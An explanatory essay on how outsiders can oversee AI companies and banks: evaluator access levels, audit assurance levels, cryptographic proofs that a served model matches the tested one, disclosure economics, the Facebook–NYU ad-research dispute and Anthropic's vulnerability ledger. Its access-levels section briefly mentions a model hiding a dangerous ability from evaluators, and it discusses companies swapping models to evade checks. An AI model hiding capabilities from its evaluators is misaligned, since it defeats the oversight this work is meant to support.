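The supervisors had access and legal powers but did too little with them. The review blamed the bank's managers, but also weaker rules and a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence when they should have acted. Outsiders could find the bond losses in the bank's accounts, but they couldn't see the supervisors' warnings, or how slowly supervisors were following them up, until the Federal Reserve released normally secret records after the collapse. Publishing the warnings earlier might have forced the bank to change course, or it might have started the run sooner. The regulator could have published less sensitive information, such as the number of banks with warnings open for over a year, without naming the banks.

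Two regulators have since made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Their new standards are meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and paperwork, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Silicon Valley Bank's failure provides some evidence for and against this change. Supervisors with 31 warnings to follow up may have paid too little attention to the most serious problem, but a higher bar could have delayed the finding on interest rates even further. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to drop the new policies, partly because of risks from AI.

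Examiners can also become too close to a bank. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a letter in which Congress's audit office renewed its concern that the FDIC has no rule for rotating the managers who oversee particular banks. AI companies would find such a rule harder to follow because there are so few qualified evaluators to rotate.

Banks and AI companies both worry about leaks. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that bank regulators will limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, use on-site reviews instead, and notify banks within 72 hours if their data is compromised. An AI company could ask its evaluators to take the same precautions without narrowing what they may examine.

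Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no settled funding. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would let readers see how far an audit's conclusions depend on the company's word. At level 1, which reflects the best current practice, auditors mostly assess a particular system. They might confirm that the model a company supplied gets roughly the test scores the company reported. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole, so they could also check whether staff followed the company's safety policy when deciding to release the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a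 near-term goal for the leading companies.

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes close to level 2, at least in access. But an auditor at that level couldn't rule out that the company had hidden a model or supplied false records. That would require level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. An auditor who approved a company's monitoring in March would have to withdraw that approval if the company replaced its monitoring system in May. They also propose that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the unredacted report. They suggest a nonprofit to watch the auditors, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such oversight might have helped with a problem like Silicon Valley Bank's, where nobody outside the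 regulator could see that the regulator's staff were acting too slowly.

### A taxonomy of evaluator access

A company that promises "deep access" could mean many things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three levels:

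| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | Models that are much more capable than the last |
| AL3 | Examine all its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | Models whose release depends on the results |

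More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which a model has a dangerous ability and evaluators fail to find it. With AL1 access, evaluators can find a dangerous ability by prompting the model, but if it refuses or does badly, they may not know whether it lacks the ability or is hiding it. With AL3 access, they can retrain the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

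The extra access has risks. Outsiders can use the word probabilities from AL2 to work out details of a model's design, which is a commercial secret, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries would probably be enough, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and on-site rooms where evaluators read documents.

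The levels are meant to help interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They make a company's promise specific enough for others to check, though they can't verify anything by themselves. Separating the three parts also helps because real access is often uneven across them. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had less access to the main model than AL1 provides, but much more information.

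### Proving which model produced an answer

Even with full access to a model, evaluators usually have to trust that it is the one the company's customers use. A company could let them test one model and then serve customers a cheaper or riskier one. A cryptographic proof can now expose that switch without revealing the model's weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and several academic collaborators released in November 2026. The company publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes the exact weights without disclosing them. When the model answers a prompt, the company can produce a proof that those weights generated the answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof. If the answers given to evaluators and to customers match the same commitment, they came from the same model.

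Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is about 19 megabytes and takes a checker about 17 seconds to verify. The main drawback is that making proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as just running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

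A company doesn't have to prove every answer, though. Proving one in a thousand would raise its computing costs by about 7%. If the company secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, an evaluator who demanded proof of 300 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the company can't predict which answers the evaluator will choose and can still produce the proofs afterwards.

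The proofs also depend on the software that makes and checks them. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that was about 15 times faster than the best full proof available to its developers, in a test on a much smaller model. Checking larger models may also be feasible, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system designed to handle one with 671 billion parameters.

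If a company agreed to take part, an evaluator could use these tools today to confirm that a sample of the company's answers came from the model the evaluator had tested. The proofs wouldn't show whether that model is safe, how the company trained it, or whether the company runs another model internally that it never committed to. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* proposes proofs of how much computing a training run used and what kind of data went into it, and argues that companies would accept an overhead of only a few per cent. FlashProve's overhead for running a model is far higher, so for now an evaluator who wants to know whether training rewarded deception has to read the company's records.

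## How to tell genuine confidentiality from evasion

Outsiders can learn something from an organisation's decision to withhold information, even if they can't see the information itself. How much they learn depends on whether an organisation with good findings would ever stay silent. If it wouldn't, silence indicates that the findings are bad. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about his product, and found that buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman independently reached much the same result that year.

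Suppose five AI companies have tested how well their models resist misuse and scored 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each can publish its score for free but can't lie about it. Customers know the five scores but not which company got which, and they value each company at the score they expect it to have.

1. If every company stays silent, customers expect 60, the average, from each. The companies with 100 and 80 do better by publishing, so they publish.
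2. Customers now expect 40 from the three silent companies. The company with 60 publishes.
3. Customers expect 30 from the remaining two. The company with 40 publishes.
4. Only the company with 20 is silent, so customers know its score anyway.

Economists call this unravelling. It requires fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful, and disclosure that costs nothing, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out. Customers also have to be suspicious enough, but in laboratory experiments people often think better of a silent seller than they should.

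### Innocent reasons for silence

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early when publishing is costly. In his model, which Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a manager publishes news above a certain threshold and withholds the rest. Suppose publishing costs each of the five companies the equivalent of 25 points, because rivals learn from the details. The companies with 100 and 80 still publish. The company with 60 would be left with 35 if it published, but customers value it at 40 if it stays silent alongside the bottom two. So it stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the worst company.

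A real danger in publishing acts like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, at least for an organisation that cares about the harm or expects people to blame it. If the danger is great enough, even an organisation with the best findings will stay silent. Customers in the model know what disclosure costs, but outsiders often can't tell which organisations hold dangerous information. An organisation with bad findings and nothing dangerous to protect can therefore give the same reason for silence as one that is protecting people.

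Silence can also be innocent when a company has nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers keep quiet even about facts whose release wouldn't hurt their firm's earnings because investors can't be sure a silent manager knows anything. Suppose publishing is free again, but five more companies never tested their models and would have scored 60 on average. The companies that scored 40 and 20 can now hide among them, because customers expect a score of about 51 from any silent company.

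When outsiders don't know which tests an AI company ran, it can leave out an embarrassing result and look like a company that never ran the test. It could give up this ability by publishing a list of tests before running them, which would reveal no results.

### An example with invented numbers

To judge why an organisation is withholding information, an evaluator needs some idea of how often the reason is genuine confidentiality and how often it is evasion. Nobody has measured this, so the following numbers are invented.

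In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 20% have damaging findings, and for 30% publication would be dangerous whatever the findings were. The two problems are unrelated, so 60 organisations have both. The 440 organisations with at least one problem withhold their findings, and 200 of them have damaging findings. An evaluator who learns that an organisation is withholding should therefore raise the probability of damaging findings from 20% to about 45%. That justifies asking more questions, but more than half of the organisations that withhold have nothing damaging to hide.

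Now a trustworthy evaluator offers all 440 a confidential review of everything they have withheld. Of those with damaging findings, 30% accept, perhaps because they expect the findings to come out anyway. Of the others, 90% accept.

| Group | With damaging findings | Without | Share with damaging findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All withholders | 200 | 240 | 45% |
| Accept the review | 60 | 216 | 22% |
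| Refuse the review | 140 | 24 | 85% |

Withholders with damaging findings are seven times as likely to refuse the offer as those without (70% against 10%), so a refusal is evidence of evasion. It isn't proof, because about one refuser in seven has nothing damaging to hide. The 60 organisations that accept despite damaging findings are less of a problem, because a thorough reviewer will find what they withheld.

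The offer works by reducing how much companies lose when they disclose. Suppose a reviewer could confirm each of the five companies' scores while keeping the details secret, and this reduced the loss from 25 points to five. The companies with scores of 60 and 40 would then reveal them too, and only the company with the lowest score would stay silent.

The result depends heavily on how many innocent organisations accept. If fear of leaks cuts their acceptance rate to 60%, the refusers include 96 innocent organisations instead of 24, and the share of refusers with damaging findings falls from 85% to 59%. So an evaluator with poor computer security learns less from a refusal, and is also more dangerous to let in.

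An organisation can defeat the test by accepting a narrowed review. Suppose organisations can choose which dates the reviewer examines, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. Those with damaging findings can steer the reviewer away from them, so 90% of them now accept as well. Of the 396 organisations that accept, 180 have damaging findings, as do 20 of the 44 that refuse. That is 45% of each group, so the evaluator learns nothing from who accepted. The public may be worse off, because up to 180 organisations with damaging findings now have a clean report. An evaluator should give an organisation credit for accepting only if the reviewer can follow the evidence beyond the original scope.

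The example also assumes that whether findings are dangerous to publish is unrelated to whether they are damaging, but in AI the two often go together, as with a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge. If all 200 organisations with damaging findings, and 100 others, have findings that would be dangerous to publish, then 300 withhold. All of them have a true protective reason, yet two-thirds have damaging findings, so an evaluator who confirms the danger has not shown that the findings are good.

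### Six signs of a genuine reason

An evaluator who can't offer a confidential review has to rely on other signs. A sign is useful only if organisations with a genuine reason for confidentiality show it more often than evasive ones do, usually because they can show it more easily.

| Sign | Why it suggests a genuine reason | How an organisation can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| It names a specific harm | People who fear a harm can usually explain who could do what with the information | Name a real harm from one page and withhold the whole file |
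| It withholds little | An organisation with good findings wants readers to see as many of them as possible | Black out only the damaging line, or never write it down |
| It sets an end date | Many dangers pass, but a damaging finding may stay embarrassing for years | Keep extending the date, or set it after the decision that the information would affect |
| It accepts a confidential reviewer | A discreet reviewer won't spread dangerous details but can discover bad findings | Choose a friendly reviewer or narrow the review |
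| It doesn't release flattering details of the same kind | If a type of detail is dangerous, it is dangerous when it makes the organisation look good too | Let journalists or investors have the flattering details privately |
| Its reason doesn't change when someone answers it | A person with a real worry either accepts the answer or explains what is wrong with it | Begin with a reason nobody can answer, such as the mosaic argument |

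An organisation with a sound reason for secrecy may lack some of these signs. An intelligence agency may be unable to name the harm disclosure would cause without exposing the informant it wants to protect. A company may change its reason because its lawyers found a better one, so Roche's shifting reasons in the Tamiflu dispute were suspicious but did not prove evasion.

Accepting a confidential reviewer is the most informative sign of genuine confidentiality if the review is broad, because the reviewer could discover evasion. Managed access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would make it harder for the organisation to narrow the review. Withholding flattering details is also fairly hard to fake, because the organisation gives up good publicity. Naming a harm that disclosure would cause is easier. An evasive organisation can also easily keep redactions narrow if the damaging passage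 is short, which is why METR's four criteria also include whether a redaction matters to a dispute.

Evaluators can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a named harm, a narrow redaction and an end date are each twice as common among organisations with genuine reasons for confidentiality as among those without. If the three were independent, finding all of them would multiply the odds of a genuine reason by eight. But one competent lawyer can quickly supply all three, and if they usually arise that way, finding all of them multiplies the odds by little more than two.

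### Facebook and the New York University researchers

Facebook keeps a public archive of political ads, but in 2020 it didn't show exactly how advertisers had targeted them. Researchers at New York University built a browser extension, Ad Observer, to find out. About 16,000 volunteers installed it. When Facebook showed one of them an ad, the extension sent the researchers a copy, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing it. Laura Edelson, who co-led the project, told Congress that their data showed more than 100,000 political ads were missing from Facebook's archive (*Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, 2021).

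Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020 that the extension would break its rules. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop, and on 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and other data, including data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. He said Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

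That order was part of Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019 over privacy violations. These included the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users through an academic's app. Facebook therefore had good reason to be nervous about academics who collected data on its users.

The FTC replied publicly two days after Facebook disabled the accounts. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), then acting head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He noted that Facebook had by then admitted that the order didn't require it to disable the accounts. He complained that Facebook had not warned the agency, although the company's general counsel had promised timely communication only a week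 earlier. He added that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

The privacy claim was weaker than it sounded. Edelson said the "users" whose names the extension collected were advertisers, such as ExxonMobil or a presidential campaign, and Facebook's archive already named them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that it reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. It checked the code and the volunteers' consent screens, and found that the extension didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. Anyone could repeat the check, because the code was public. Mozilla wasn't a neutral reviewer, since it had criticised Facebook over transparency, but if it had missed a problem in the code, Facebook could have pointed to the lines responsible.

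The best defence of Facebook concerns legal risk. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought the project obviously increased that risk for a company "with a giant target on its back", according to CJR's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021). If a later version of the extension had leaked something private, few people would have excused Facebook because the researchers meant well. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor who had worked in enforcement at another federal agency, replied that Facebook could have asked the FTC for guidance, as companies routinely do. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argues that Facebook was right on the core issue but handled it badly.

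Some of the signs favour Facebook. It named a specific harm, and it had objected to unauthorised data collection for a year, so its main reason didn't change. It also offered the researchers targeting data from the 2020 election, which Clark described as more comprehensive than theirs. They declined, and Edelson objected that the data covered only the three months before the election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen. The offer was much like a narrowed review, since Facebook chose the dates and the ads. Researchers who relied on that data would also have struggled to find out which ads were missing from Facebook's archive.

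The other signs point more toward evasion. The company already published advertisers' names when it controlled the publication. It set no end date, and the accounts were still disabled eight weeks later. It stopped citing the FTC's order as a requirement as soon as people checked the claim.

The penalty also did little about the privacy harm Facebook had alleged. Edelson testified that the extension kept working after Facebook disabled the accounts, so volunteers could still send in their ads. But the researchers lost access to the archive's data feed and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, which stopped other research that embarrassed Facebook. They had used this data in a study that found posts from sources of misinformation got six times as much engagement as factual news.

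Facebook's privacy case against the NYU extension looks more like evasion than protection, although some of those involved were probably sincere. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, written by someone who had discussed the issue with Facebook staff for years, concludes that the company was considering its reputation and finances as well as privacy. Facebook's case would have been much stronger if it had let an independent engineer test the extension and, if the extension failed, acted only against it.

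### Delaying disclosure until someone fixes the flaw

Software security has a more settled practice for keeping dangerous information secret. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maintainers privately, gives them a deadline to fix it, and then publishes. The initial secrecy protects users, because attackers could otherwise use the flaw before anyone had a fix. The deadline limits how long secrecy can protect an embarrassed vendor, who might leave the flaw unfixed if customers would never find out.

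Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a software flaw privately to its maintainer before publishing it, shows several signs of genuine confidentiality. The harm is specific, and the secrecy covers the details of one flaw and has an end date. The maintainer also sees the whole report and has good reason to dispute it if it is wrong.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the company aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a fix comes out. It generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install the fix. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

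These end dates are flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic reserves the right to adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances". Some flaws take unusually long to fix, so a rule without exceptions would sometimes help attackers. But an outsider can't easily tell whether an extension is necessary or just convenient.

Anthropic's secrecy also protected a claim about its own product. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of which had to stay secret until someone fixed them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the flaws were serious, or even whether they existed. This is a version of the problem Dye described, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that has found thousands of flaws from one that has found a few dozen if the flaws are unpublished.

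### Anthropic's public ledger

In May 2026 Anthropic published a ledger of its findings that partly solves this problem. Anthropic writes up each flaw in a file, publishes a hash of the file, and publishes the file itself later. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the text. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and get the same string, but nobody can recover the file from the string, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string.

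Outsiders learn about each flaw in stages. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the ledger shows only the string and a date. After the report, it adds severity ratings from Claude and any other assessors. When the disclosure period ends, it names the program and the type of flaw and normally links to the file. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, anyone can then download the file and check it against the earlier string. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't since rewritten the finding to make it look better.

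The ledger can't prove that a finding is real, because a mistaken report produces a valid string just as a correct one does. The dates are less reliable than the strings. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a string first appeared, so an outsider needs an old copy of the ledger to verify a date. There is some independent record of the opening totals, because Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied them to a public mailing list the day after the launch. They were 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects.

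Anthropic promises never to remove a string, but it can withdraw a finding. If it withdraws one before revealing it, the public sees only the string, the date and the word "withdrawn". It had withdrawn 419 findings by November. Most of these withdrawals may be routine, since even editing a file creates a new entry and cancels the old one. But a company that wanted to hide its false alarms could use the same procedure, so it would help if an outside reviewer read a random sample of the withdrawn files.

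### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has used the ledger to argue that Anthropic exaggerated. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points to 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, and calls this "a staggering failure". The figures that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November are more complicated:

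| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

Cornelißen, who runs a smaller AI search for software flaws, compared the two accounts in *Glasswing* (2026). He found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but used the lower count of fixes. The higher count, 629, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also divided the fixes by all suspected flaws, including those not yet reported to maintainers, who couldn't have acted on them. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which is still low, but many of the reports were recent.

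VulnCheck was also too generous to Anthropic in describing all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", since many show little more than a string and a severity rating. The other 30,617 suspected flaws aren't in the ledger, so outsiders can't check them even later.

Anthropic's stated reason for holding back most of these findings is that it doesn't have enough people to check them, not that they are dangerous (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). In October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. The reason is believable, and holding back unchecked findings is better than flooding volunteers with false alarms. But some flaws that Anthropic or its partners have confirmed are still unreported, and attackers may find them first. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has tracked the ledger since its launch, found 18 flaws that maintainers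 had fixed before Anthropic told them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, given how many the company has withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The figure covers only the roughly 17% of findings that six outside firms have reviewed. Anthropic engaged these firms and sends them the flaws that look most serious first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. Findings also count as real even if someone had already reported them or the maintainer doesn't think they're worth fixing. The figure can therefore overstate how useful the findings are even if it is correct.

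Maintainers provide a more independent check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that 19 of the 34 assessed so far were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 94.2%, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Curl is also just one unusually well-tested program, so a separate success rate for the unchecked reports would be more useful.

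Some of the evidence against Anthropic comes from figures the company chose to publish. In September, Garrity compared the severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high-severity, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic had published the two ratings side by side. In November it also lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates, and explained why. A company using secrecy only to protect its marketing would probably have published only the number of flaws found.

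Anthropic's record on end dates is weaker. Garrity noted in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that ten findings were past the 90-day deadline and still sealed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. He also pointed out that Anthropic said in one part of its policy that it would release details as soon as a fix came out, and in another that it would release them 45 days later. Anthropic then left the ledger unchanged until late August, so for about three months nobody outside the company could see whether it was keeping to its deadlines. Staff may have been too busy checking flaws to update it, but an end date is of little use if outsiders can't tell when it has passed.

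On balance, Anthropic has a genuine reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, and it gives outsiders an unusually good way to check those details later. Outsiders can only partly check its claim about the number of serious flaws, because most of the suspected ones aren't in the ledger. The shorter deadlines will make the end dates easier to test. Anyone who saves a copy of the ledger in January 2027 can check in March how many of the serious flaws Anthropic reported in January are still sealed.
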